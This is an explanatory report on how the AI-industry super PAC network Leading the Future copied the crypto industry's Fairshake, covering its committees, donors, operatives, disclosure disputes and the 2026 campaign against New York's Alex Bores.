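# Fairshake as the Model for the AI Super PAC Leading the Future

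## How Fairshake worked in the 2024 elections

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network of US political committees, spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections and gained a reputation as a kingmaker. The backers of Leading the Future used its design for their own network, which works to elect candidates who favour light regulation of artificial intelligence and defeat those who do not. They launched it in August 2025 and announced more than $100 million for it. Citation Needed, the journalist Molly White's project tracking industry money in politics, lists Leading the Future as explicitly modelled on Fairshake.

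### The legal vehicles

Both networks are built around super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling let corporations spend directly on federal elections and a Washington appeals court decided *SpeechNow*, the case that the LPE Project credits with creating super PACs. Daniel Weiner of the Brennan Center for Justice called the federal rules on coordination "pretty weak" in an interview for *Fact-checking Rep. Katie Porter’s claims that billionaires ‘rigged’ California’s Senate primary* (Czopek and Jacobson, 2024).

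A super PAC mostly buys advertising through independent expenditures, which are funds it spends to support or oppose a named candidate without coordinating with any campaign. It must report these to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so outsiders can follow most of what Fairshake did. In a report of 12 September 2024, for example, Defend American Jobs (2024), one of Fairshake's committees, listed a single media buy of $7,621,588.87 for the Republican Senate candidate in Ohio.

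The public cannot always trace all of a network's money, because the network can also include a 501(c)(4). This type of nonprofit, named for a section of the tax code, may do political advocacy and need not disclose its donors publicly.

### Founders, donors and parts

Crypto firms built Fairshake in 2023, a bad year for them in Washington. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was arguing in court that the government should regulate cryptocurrencies like stocks and bonds, which would have subjected trading firms to a wide range of disclosure and investor-protection laws. The industry wanted Congress to let the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversee its markets instead. Meanwhile a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed exchange FTX and until then the industry's best-known political donor, of fraud. Many firms warned that they would leave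 the country or go under unless the rules changed, according to Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*

Three companies supplied most of the money: Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange; Ripple, which sells blockchain payment technology; and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in both crypto and AI. They had given $68.5 million of the $84.8 million the network had raised by the end of 2023, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase, a16z boost super PAC donations as US Senate races intensify* (2024). Each gave another $25 million around the start of June 2024, bringing the total to $161 million, according to Rowe's *Coinbase donates $25 million to super PAC Fairshake* (2024). Chris Lehane, a political strategist who later became OpenAI's head of global affairs, also joined Coinbase's board that year, according to Fox News' *Scott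 Bessent reveals how cryptocurrency fits into Trump administration's economic picture*.

Fairshake led a network of three super PACs. It collected most of the donations and passed money to two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which spends only on Republican candidates, and Protect Progress, which spends only on Democratic ones. The affiliates did little fundraising of their own. Of the $59.1 million that Defend American Jobs took in, $54.55 million came from other committees, according to Citation Needed's *Follow the Crypto 2024*. It received $20 million from Fairshake on 8 August 2024, days before it began its campaign in Ohio. This arrangement let the same donors spend in Republican and Democratic primaries at once and present the network as nonpartisan.

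The Cedar Innovation Foundation, a 501(c)(4) formed in early 2023, operated alongside the super PACs. Its donors are mostly unknown, though *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (White, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Coinbase is one of them. Josh Vlasto, who now co-leads Leading the Future, was a spokesman for both the foundation and Fairshake.

### The method

Fairshake raised a great deal of money before anyone had voted and made sure politicians knew about it. "Money moves the needle," Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, told Axios, in a remark that Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* quotes. Coinbase announced its June gift in a blog post. In August 2024, Fairshake's affiliates announced that they would spend about $12 million supporting Bernie Moreno, the Republican Senate candidate in Ohio, and $3 million supporting two Democrats, Ruben Gallego in Arizona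 and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan. Axios' *Crypto Super PACs place bets in both parties* (2024) put the fund behind the affiliates at $200 million. The affiliates later spent several times what they had announced.

The network spent its money very unevenly. Mueller counts 65 congressional races in which it was active. Four Senate contests (Ohio, Arizona, Michigan and the California primary) took about $70 million, more than half of the total, which leaves an average of roughly $1 million for each of the other 61. Many of those smaller sums went to friendly candidates who were likely to win anyway. A person with direct knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations told Mueller that it entered a lot of races for the headline, "because they knew it might be a sure thing." Fairshake was just as careful to avoid defeats. It largely stayed out of the Massachusetts race in which the Republican John Deaton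 ran on an openly pro-crypto platform against Senator Elizabeth Warren, the industry's most prominent critic, and lost by nearly 20 points.

Some industry executives objected to Fairshake helping any Democrat. The investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who gave Fairshake $5 million in 2024, have since put more than $21 million into a super PAC that backs only allies of President Trump. But supporting both parties gave the industry some protection whichever party won, and let it influence primaries in safe seats, where the primary usually decides who goes to Congress.

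Fairshake's ads were about candidates' character or records. Its committees spent tens of millions of dollars in battleground races without mentioning crypto, as Fortune (2024) observed in a column that also doubted whether the "crypto voter" exists. If few people vote on digital assets, ads about them are a waste of money. Politicians still saw who had paid for the ads.

That second audience matters more for deterrence, the last part of the method. A legislator thinking of voting against the industry has to consider the chance that Fairshake will spend $10 million against her in the next primary. Fairshake can put pressure on hundreds of members of Congress at once while spending money only in the races it picks, because any of them could be a target. Its unspent money adds to that pressure. Fairshake carried over $64 million from 2024 and had more than $140 million for the midterms by August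 2025. A crypto advocate described the purpose to Mueller as building a "mystique", the sense that crossing the industry ends a career. This also explains Fairshake's interest in sure winners, since a threat is more credible from a group that seldom loses.

Candidates could stay in the industry's favor with little effort. Stand With Crypto, a 501(c)(4) that Coinbase launched in August 2023, graded candidates on their friendliness to crypto and gave the California congressman Adam Schiff an A for one statement on his campaign website. Mike Rogers, Slotkin's Republican opponent in Michigan, had said in 2017 that he was no fan of Bitcoin but had become a supporter by 2024. Fairshake's network still backed Slotkin with more than $10 million, and Rogers complained that $3 million was evidently the price of moving from an F to an A.

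### Katie Porter in California

Fairshake's first large campaign was against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman from Orange County who was running for an open Senate seat. She was an odd target because, according to Mueller, she had no settled position on crypto. The best evidence against her was her closeness to Warren, her mentor. In California, the top two primary candidates advance to November regardless of party, and Porter was realistically competing with Steve Garvey, a Republican and former baseball player, for second place behind Schiff.

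CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024) reported the first ad on 13 February, three weeks before the vote. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that by 28 February Fairshake had spent over $6 million and was aiming digital ads at crypto owners, a young group whose votes Porter needed. Citation Needed's *Follow the Crypto 2024* puts the final sum at $10,044,813, about nine-tenths of what the lead committee had spent on all federal elections up to then. Fairshake's ads called Porter a fake and a hypocrite and said she had taken money from drug companies, oil companies and bank executives. The Sacramento Bee rated that claim mostly false, and Google removed one of the ads for breaking its advertising policies.

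Porter finished third on 5 March. Fairshake boasted that her alliance with Warren had "ended her career in Congress", but the Los Angeles Times article *How cryptocurrency executives helped decide the California Senate primary* (2024) reports considerable doubt about that claim. Schiff and his allies had run many ads across the state that called Garvey too conservative for California. They aimed to rally Republicans behind him and keep Porter out of the top two. Garvey's support rose in the polls as those ads ran. Schiff also had the better-known name and the backing of Nancy Pelosi. Dennis Kelleher of the watchdog group Better Markets, a regular opponent of the crypto industry, was "extremely skeptical" that Fairshake had made any difference.

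Some evidence suggests that Fairshake's ads in the final weeks may have hurt Porter. She got a smaller share of the vote than late polls had predicted, and a spokesman for a group that supported her thought the ads had contributed significantly to the result. But she finished a distant third. Fairshake decided the race only if its ads accounted for the whole gap between her and Garvey, and no published evidence comes close to establishing that.

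### Sherrod Brown in Ohio

Brown, a three-term Democratic senator, was a far more obvious opponent. He was an ally of the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, and chaired the Banking Committee, through which crypto legislation had to pass. Moreno had founded a company that put car titles on a blockchain.

Defend American Jobs spent $40,134,927 supporting Moreno, according to Follow the Crypto, White's earlier tracker. Sludge (2024) calculated from FEC records that the committee spent virtually all of it between 13 August and 12 September, at more than $1.1 million a day. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Moreno had erased a six-point deficit by late October, and he won in November. The committee immediately took credit, saying of Brown in a statement that Fortune (2024) printed, "Thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." Tim Scott, the Republican who succeeded Brown as chairman of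 the Banking Committee, later told a crypto conference that the industry had "literally" put Moreno in the Senate.

The $40 million from Fairshake's affiliate paid for about 8% of all the advertising in the Ohio race and perhaps a sixth of the Republican share. Campaigns and outside groups bought $477 million of advertising in total, split about evenly between the sides, according to AdImpact figures reported by Signal Cleveland. The affiliate's money tipped the balance of spending slightly towards Moreno.

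The presidential race probably mattered more than the ads. According to Brookings, Brown received 108,669 more votes in Ohio than Kamala Harris, and Moreno received 322,733 fewer than Trump. By that measure, Moreno was a weak candidate for a Republican that year, and he won in a state that Trump carried easily. Tim Ryan, the Democrat who lost Ohio's previous Senate race, told Signal Cleveland that the national party had lost credibility with working-class voters. The ads may still have mattered in a close race, but the vote totals are also consistent with Brown losing without them.

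### The 91% win rate

PowerMap (2026), a website on money in politics, reports that 91% of the candidates Fairshake backed in the 2024 general election won. This rate gives every race equal weight, so the $40 million spent in Ohio counts no more than the $511,329 that Protect Progress spent on Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democratic congressman from California. Backing candidates in safe seats also raises the rate, and PowerMap acknowledges that some of the winners would have won anyway.

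Mueller found another reason for caution in Fairshake's overlap with AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. AIPAC, its super PAC or its employees also spent money in 61 of Fairshake's 65 races, and insiders complained that Fairshake was following AIPAC's lead, which Fairshake denied. The overlap alone is weak evidence, because AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates and would have overlapped with almost anyone. The timing and size of spending in individual races are better evidence. AIPAC's super PAC spent $9.87 million against the New York Democrat Jamaal Bowman, starting in mid-May, and Fairshake spent $2.08 million against him starting a month later. Fairshake has a better claim to have influenced close House races in Arizona, Texas and Washington, where it spent earlier than AIPAC and far more.

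### What the industry obtained from Congress

In the summer of 2025, the new Congress enacted the crypto industry's first big law, the GENIUS Act. It sets rules for stablecoins, which are crypto tokens that hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Several members whom Fairshake had helped to elect sat on the committees that drafted it. Republicans were short of the 60 votes that most bills need to advance in the Senate, so some Democrats must have helped the law pass. Fear of Fairshake may have influenced their votes, but it is hard to say how much, because legislators do not announce such a motive and some Democrats wanted stablecoin rules on the merits.

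Votes by Republicans are even weaker evidence. White points to Randy Fine and Jimmy Patronis, who won special elections in Florida in 2025 with crypto money and then voted for the industry's bills. Both represent deeply Republican districts, and almost any Republican from there would have voted the same way. Some of the relief came from the SEC rather than Congress. The agency dropped its aggressive approach to crypto after Trump took office and put Paul Atkins, a former adviser to the industry, in charge.

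The industry wanted Congress to make that change permanent through the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act), known as the "market-structure" bill. It would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, with the CFTC taking the larger share. The House passed a version in 2025. Vlasto called the legislation "the most important vote members will take this Congress", and Stand With Crypto planned to grade incumbents on it. The bill failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026, when a motion to take it up lost 49 to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) attributed the defeat to entrenched Democratic opposition.

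This is the strongest evidence against the deterrence argument. Crypto super PACs had held $221 million early that year, most of it Fairshake's, and the election was seven weeks away. Yet every Democrat voted no, according to an account relayed by Daodu (2026) in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*. That would include Gallego and Slotkin, whom the network had supported with about $20 million in total. Money that helps a friendly Democrat into the Senate evidently does not buy her vote on a bill her whole party opposes, especially one the president has championed.

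The bill lapses if the Senate does not pass it by 3 January 2027. In mid-November 2026, Daodu thought the Senate was unlikely to meet that deadline. That month's elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January and returned Brown to the Senate (crypto research regulation lab, 2026, *8 questions I'm watching right now*). House Democrats are reportedly discussing their own broader market-structure bill, which would build on an investor-protection proposal by Representative Maxine Waters.

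## How Leading the Future was built on Fairshake's pattern

### The launch

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025, and its founders announced it ten days later. In a press release reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), they called it "the first comprehensive, bipartisan effort by the AI industry" to elect sympathetic candidates on a large scale. The supporters they named were Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna; the technology investor Ron Conway; Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir; and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine.

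Leading the Future launched after talks between Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI. McCune's firm was a main donor to Fairshake, and Lehane had helped launch it.

Lehane's role in creating the new network is disputed. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that he was one of several people who advised on setting up the super PACs and their nonprofit. People in AI policy circles also believe that he picked Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, to help run the operation. OpenAI and Leading the Future neither confirmed nor denied this when Transformer asked. An OpenAI spokeswoman did confirm that the founders had consulted Lehane in 2025, but said he had no current involvement.

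The press release does not mention Fairshake. Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt, told the Wall Street Journal that they were building a "counterforce" to people who wanted to slow down AI and create "a patchwork of regulation". Reporters made the comparison with Fairshake. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the Journal wrote that the group hoped to emulate Fairshake's success, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported much the same for Fortune in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, wrote that there was "no missing" the resemblance. By September 2026 the comparison was standard. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a study by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election-finance rules, describes the AI donors as "closely tracking" the crypto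 industry's model.

None of this is an admission by the founders. The better evidence is in how they organized the network and whom they hired.

### The parts of the network

| Part | Fairshake's network | Leading the Future's network |
|---|---|---|
| Lead super PAC | Fairshake | Leading the Future (registered 15 August 2025) |
| Republican affiliate | Defend American Jobs | American Mission (registered 20 August 2025) |
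| Democratic affiliate | Protect Progress | Think Big (registered 15 October 2025) |
| Nonprofit with undisclosed donors | Cedar Innovation Foundation | Build American AI (public from October 2025) |
| Candidate scorecards | Coinbase's Stand With Crypto | A task for the network's own nonprofits |
| Committee for a single issue within the industry's agenda | None | Building the Future (first ads in October 2026) |

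Leading the Future's two party affiliates are close copies of Fairshake's. Campaign Legal Center (2026) pointed out in a complaint to the FEC that their websites carried the same mission statement, with "Republican" in one and "Democratic" in the other. The lead committee also funded them identically at first, giving each $5 million on 15 December 2025 and again on 24 February 2026, according to *Leading the Future* (2026) by the campaign finance tracker Transformer.

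Leading the Future's founders took Fairshake's division of labour further in one respect. Fairshake's lead committee bought its own ads against Katie Porter, but Leading the Future's lead committee had reported no independent expenditures by early June 2026, because its affiliates did the spending. The network's attacks on Alex Bores, a New York Democrat, therefore came from Think Big, a committee whose stated purpose is to elect Democrats.

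The network also works in state politics, which Fairshake did not need to do in its 2024 campaign for seats in Congress. Many of the rules the AI industry dislikes are state laws, and the founders chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio for their first operations. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the lead committee sent $3 million to a Florida offshoot, American Mission Florida, in early 2026. The offshoot supported Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor.

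Build American AI does the issue advertising. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it as an offshoot that would promote the industry's legislative program in Congress and the states. A nonprofit of this type can also run ads about particular candidates. According to NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet, if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat", it only has to report its total fundraising to the Internal Revenue Service once a year. In 2025 Build American AI and Leading the Future ran a $10 million campaign for a national AI law that would override state ones.

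Some of Build American AI's work was less open. The nonprofit funded a campaign that paid social media influencers to warn about Chinese AI, and the agency running it said it reported directly to Vlasto, according to the journalist Taylor Lorenz. In June 2026 the nonprofit admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X that posed as ordinary users.

Building the Future has no counterpart at Fairshake. The network created it late in the campaign to support candidates who favour data centers, the large and often unpopular facilities that house AI computers. It spent $2.5 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

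### The operatives

Vlasto is the clearest personal link between the networks. He has spoken for Fairshake since 2023, including after he took the new job, and is also Think Big's treasurer. Before 2023 he was press secretary to Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to then-Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York.

Moffatt, the Republican of the two leaders, was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. No published evidence shows that he or the firm worked for Fairshake, so the two networks share only one leader.

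Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces Targeted Victory's ties to other parts of the crypto campaign. Logan Dobson, a vice president at the firm, ran Stand With Crypto. Jill Barclay, a former managing director, was treasurer of a group that funded attacks on crypto-sceptical politicians, and she is now the legal president of Build American AI. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI day to day, was the firm's vice president of public affairs. His group has sent candidates a questionnaire about AI policy, which could be used to grade them as Stand With Crypto did.

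### The donors

The FEC filings show a smaller group of large donors than Fairshake had.

| Donor | Amount | Date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $25 million | Half on 22 August 2025, half on 11 February 2026 | Leading the Future |
| Ben Horowitz | $25 million | Half on 22 August 2025, half on 11 February 2026 | Leading the Future |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | 12 September 2025 | Leading the Future |
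| Ron Conway | $500,000 | 21 October 2025 | Think Big |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | $250,000 | By 31 December 2025 | American Mission |
| Perplexity | $100,000 | 2025 | Leading the Future |

Two investors and one couple gave almost all the money. Lonsdale's contribution looks small for someone the founders named at the launch, though he could have given more to the nonprofit without the public knowing.

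Some reported totals are too high because they count the same gift twice. In February, Andreessen Horowitz's management company made a single $25 million payment, and Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) attributes half of it to each founder. Campaign Legal Center's complaint lists $50 million from the firm on top of $25 million from each founder, so the donors on its list appear to have given $125.1 million. The correct sum is $75.1 million.

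Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI itself pays for any of this. Leamer told Transformer in May 2026 that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had ever received OpenAI money. OpenAI, which publicly distanced itself from the network that June, said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have been referring loosely to Brockman's money, but outsiders cannot check because the nonprofit does not disclose its donors.

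Conway's return helps show why party affiliates are useful. Conway, a major Democratic donor, gave Fairshake $500,000 in December 2023, according to The Block's *Key Democratic patron Ron Conway departs from top crypto super PAC Fairshake* (2024). The following August, Fairshake's Republican affiliate announced its campaign against Sherrod Brown without telling Conway, who was about to meet Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hoping to advance a crypto bill. Conway sent an angry email to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and other crypto leaders and broke with the group.

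A year later he joined some of the same people in Leading the Future. He gave the same amount as before, but to Think Big, which spends only in Democratic races. Lonsdale's company gave only to the Republican affiliate. Partisan donors can take part this way without directly funding the other side's candidates. The protection is partly symbolic, since the network's leaders control far larger sums from the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz and can send that money wherever they like.

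### The $125 million and the $75 million

In January 2026 Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left, but its lead committee's FEC report showed receipts of only $50.3 million. The committee's total reached $75.5 million by 31 March, including some bank interest, but $25 million of that arrived after the announcement. With the gifts from Conway and Lonsdale's company added to the lead committee's receipts, the gap for 2025 is about $74 million.

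The two figures differ mainly because the $125 million was for the whole network, including nonprofits that do not report to the FEC, while the $50.3 million was for one committee.

That may not explain all of it. The federal committees held $49.6 million at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), so about $20 million of the announced $70 million was held elsewhere. If the network had received $125 million, its nonprofits and state committees must have spent more than $50 million in about four months. Their only campaign from that period with a known cost was a $10 million one. The founders may have counted pledges as money raised, including $25 million that Andreessen Horowitz did not pay until February, but they have not published a breakdown.

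An inflated total would have been useful as a deterrent, but Leading the Future was still a much smaller threat than Fairshake. Fairshake's filing shows that its lead committee began 2026 with $191 million in cash, nearly four times what all of Leading the Future's federal committees held combined.

### One national framework

The founders said they would oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or delay AI's benefits, along with politicians who supported such policies. These aims were broad enough that opponents of almost any rule could argue it fell under them, if they made the case well enough.

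Leading the Future's specific goal is federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed in 2025 as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed it after objections from both parties, months before Leading the Future launched. A second attempt that year also failed. The super PAC promised to support candidates who wanted a "national regulatory framework for AI".

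The group says it favours regulation, provided Congress writes it once for the whole country. Companies that operate across state lines would otherwise have to follow up to fifty sets of rules. Its critics doubt that much regulation would follow. NOTUS called the phrase an industry "euphemism" for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the network's main rival, Public First. It wants states to keep their authority, legal protection for whistleblowers, and advance disclosure by companies that build the most capable systems.

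The disagreement depends on what Congress would put in place of the state laws. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that hundreds of AI bills had stalled in Congress by spring 2026 and that Republican leaders had shown little interest in regulating the technology. Preemption without a substantive federal law would leave companies with fewer rules than before, whatever its supporters intended. If Congress passed a strict federal law, the critics' objection would be much weaker.

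Leading the Future later showed some signs that it could accept real obligations. By mid-2026 it had endorsed New York's RAISE Act, one of the first state AI safety laws, although it had spent millions of dollars opposing Bores, the law's sponsor. Build American AI endorsed an Illinois safety bill, SB 315, after the legislature had passed it. Both endorsements came as OpenAI was becoming more supportive of such laws as a template for federal ones. But the network continued to fund candidates who opposed strict regulation, and another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had fought both measures.

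Fairshake's donors broadly agreed on what they wanted from Congress, and no rival network with tens of millions of dollars argued for the opposite. The AI industry is divided. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit, and even Leading the Future's own backers seem to want different things from a national law.

### Candidates and advertising

In its first two congressional races, the network attacked Bores and backed Chris Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk who was seeking an open Republican seat in Texas. In its ad, American Mission called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The ad did not mention AI, except perhaps indirectly in a line about technology investment to "defeat China". By late February the committee had spent about $747,000 on him, and it paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting him.

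American Mission also favored likely winners, as Fairshake did. It stayed out of the first round of a Republican primary around Lubbock, Texas. The businessman Tom Sell won 40% of the vote in that round, more than double the share of any rival, and American Mission then spent about $579,000 supporting him in the opening weeks of the runoff. The district is solidly Republican, so the runoff winner would probably go to Congress.

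Two academics who spoke to The Texas Tribune disagreed about what such spending achieves. Brian Roberts of the University of Texas at Austin described it as an effort to "elect kindred spirits" who already agreed with the industry, and noted that new members have little say over legislation. Ian Vandewalker of New York University's Brennan Center focused more on the effect on other members of Congress, who may now be afraid to anger the industry.

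Running ads that don't mention the industry is riskier for AI than it was for crypto. Polls in 2026 showed that most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centers near them, which gave Leading the Future's opponents a reason to bring up AI. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argues that Fairshake's approach worked because most people were not paying attention to crypto, and that it cannot work for a technology they increasingly worry about. Carson made a similar argument in January, saying the industry could not hope to "co-opt a complacent public".

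The two networks sometimes backed the same candidates. In April 2026, Defend American Jobs paid for mail supporting three Georgia Republicans, Clay Fuller, Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston, according to Follow the Crypto (2026). By late October, Leading the Future's network had spent about $686,000 on Fuller, $281,000 on Gaines and $960,000 on Kingston. Both networks also supported Amanda McKinney, a Republican in Washington state. Defend American Jobs had spent about $442,000 on her race by 21 July, and Leading the Future's network spent about $779,000.

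Four races are too few to show whether Fairshake and Leading the Future chose candidates together. Their shared donors and spokesman are reason to suspect a joint plan, but two networks that both look for business-friendly Republicans would often back the same candidates without one, as Fairshake and AIPAC did in 2024.

### The Delaware companies

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who funds them. In its complaint of 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center accused American Mission and Think Big of hiding who really received their money. Of the $6.7 million Think Big had spent, 96.8% went to Lantern Production Consultants, and 94.4% of American Mission's $4.4 million went to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025. Each used a mail center in Nevada as its address, had no website and had no known clients outside the network. Yet the super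 PACs reported paying them for a wide range of services, including television ads, text messages, polling and banking fees.

Under a 1983 FEC opinion, a committee can report only its main vendor, without listing subcontractors, if the vendor is separate from the committee, negotiates with it at arm's length and expects to have other customers. Campaign Legal Center argued that Lantern and Summit Ridge met none of these conditions and existed to pass money on to the firms that did the work.

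The timing and the missing clients are suggestive, but the case is circumstantial. Campaign Legal Center concedes in its complaint that public records do not show whether either company has officers or employees of its own. The law is also not fully settled. In 2022, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint because they believed a committee must name the final recipient only when the first recipient is a mere conduit.

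It is not clear that this practice came from Fairshake. In July 2026, Defend American Jobs reported paying one company to produce its ads for McKinney and another to place them, though the production company also had a Delaware address.

The sums grew after the complaint. By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's analysis of FEC records. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

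## The campaign against Alex Bores and the reaction to it

Leading the Future spent more to defeat Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Its campaign against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th District was its closest imitation of Fairshake's attack on Katie Porter. Both networks wanted to make an example of one opponent. Bores lost, as Porter had, but the winner had co-sponsored the AI law that made Bores a target.

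### Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores, a 35-year-old former Palantir employee, represents part of Manhattan's East Side in the state assembly. In October 2025 he entered the race to succeed Jerry Nadler, the retiring Democratic congressman. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary would almost certainly decide who went to Congress.

Bores had led the effort to pass the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act through the state legislature. From January 2027, the act will require the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that made the final law "narrower and less punitive" than the bill legislators passed in June 2025, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

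Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the bill. Its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025).

The network later endorsed the law but not Bores. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) attributes this largely to his support for the stricter version. The distinction was hard for outsiders to follow because Micah Lasher, another assemblymember and Bores's main rival, had also co-sponsored the law, and the network did not target him.

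### What the ads said and left out

Early on, the network criticized the RAISE Act itself. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) quotes an ad warning that laws like it would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". But before any ads appeared, Bores had told a reporter for *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) that he expected a strategy that had little to do with policy.

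In January 2026 Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, began a $326,000 ad campaign about Bores's time at Palantir, whose software Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses. *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, Wright's report for CNN, quotes the narrator as saying, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that." Federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, and most of the Democrats in the race wanted to abolish ICE.

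The ad accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from building and selling technology for ICE. He denied working on Palantir's ICE contract and said he had left the company because of it. His lawyers sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) confirmed that he was at Palantir while it held the contract and noted that the controversy over it began well before he left. This gave Think Big grounds to question his account, but it does not show that he worked on the contract.

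The ad did not mention that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's backers. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to the Republican affiliate, not to Think Big.

Later ads focused on Bores's own supporters. During a televised debate in June, Think Big ran a commercial calling him "bought and sold" by corporate interests, according to Fortune (2026). Three of the five commercials in that break were about Bores, and two of those three supported him.

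### Public First

Within months of its launch, Leading the Future faced the kind of rival that Fairshake had lacked. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart gave the rival group, Public First, much the same structure as Leading the Future. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, its Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and its Public First PAC can support either. It also has a nonprofit, Public First Action.

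Anthropic made its $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026. That month Jobs and Democracy PAC entered the New York race with $450,000, after Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Anthropic's money was supposed to pay only for educating the public about AI policy. The company stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend it on elections, according to Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

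This condition limits Anthropic's direct role but may have had little effect on what the network could spend, because if Anthropic pays for public education, the nonprofit can use more of its other donations for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million personally.

Leading the Future argued that Public First existed to serve Anthropic. Vlasto said the company, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Some of Bores's opponents agreed. Jack Schlossberg, a Kennedy heir, told Bores at a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Molly White also thought the political fight mirrored the companies' commercial rivalry.

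Carson rejected this in an interview for *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). He said Public First had raised $30 million from nonprofits before Anthropic gave anything, and described the fight as one between "two philosophical movements". According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Anthropic had given nothing more by 30 June, so its share of the $80 million was at most a quarter. Sledge links to a Reuters report of 22 July on a $20 million donation, so the company may have given again since. The nonprofit does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check Carson's account.

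The commercial argument has some merit, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and safety rules may cost a company less if it already follows similar practices. But the RAISE Act applies to Anthropic as well, and Public First's policies do not consistently favour one company. Carson told CNBC that he could accept federal preemption if Congress passed comprehensive rules.

### The money on each side

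| Committee | Backer | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | For Bores | About $13.1 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | Various donors, including an OpenAI researcher | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| A super PAC for Lasher | Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | $10 million |

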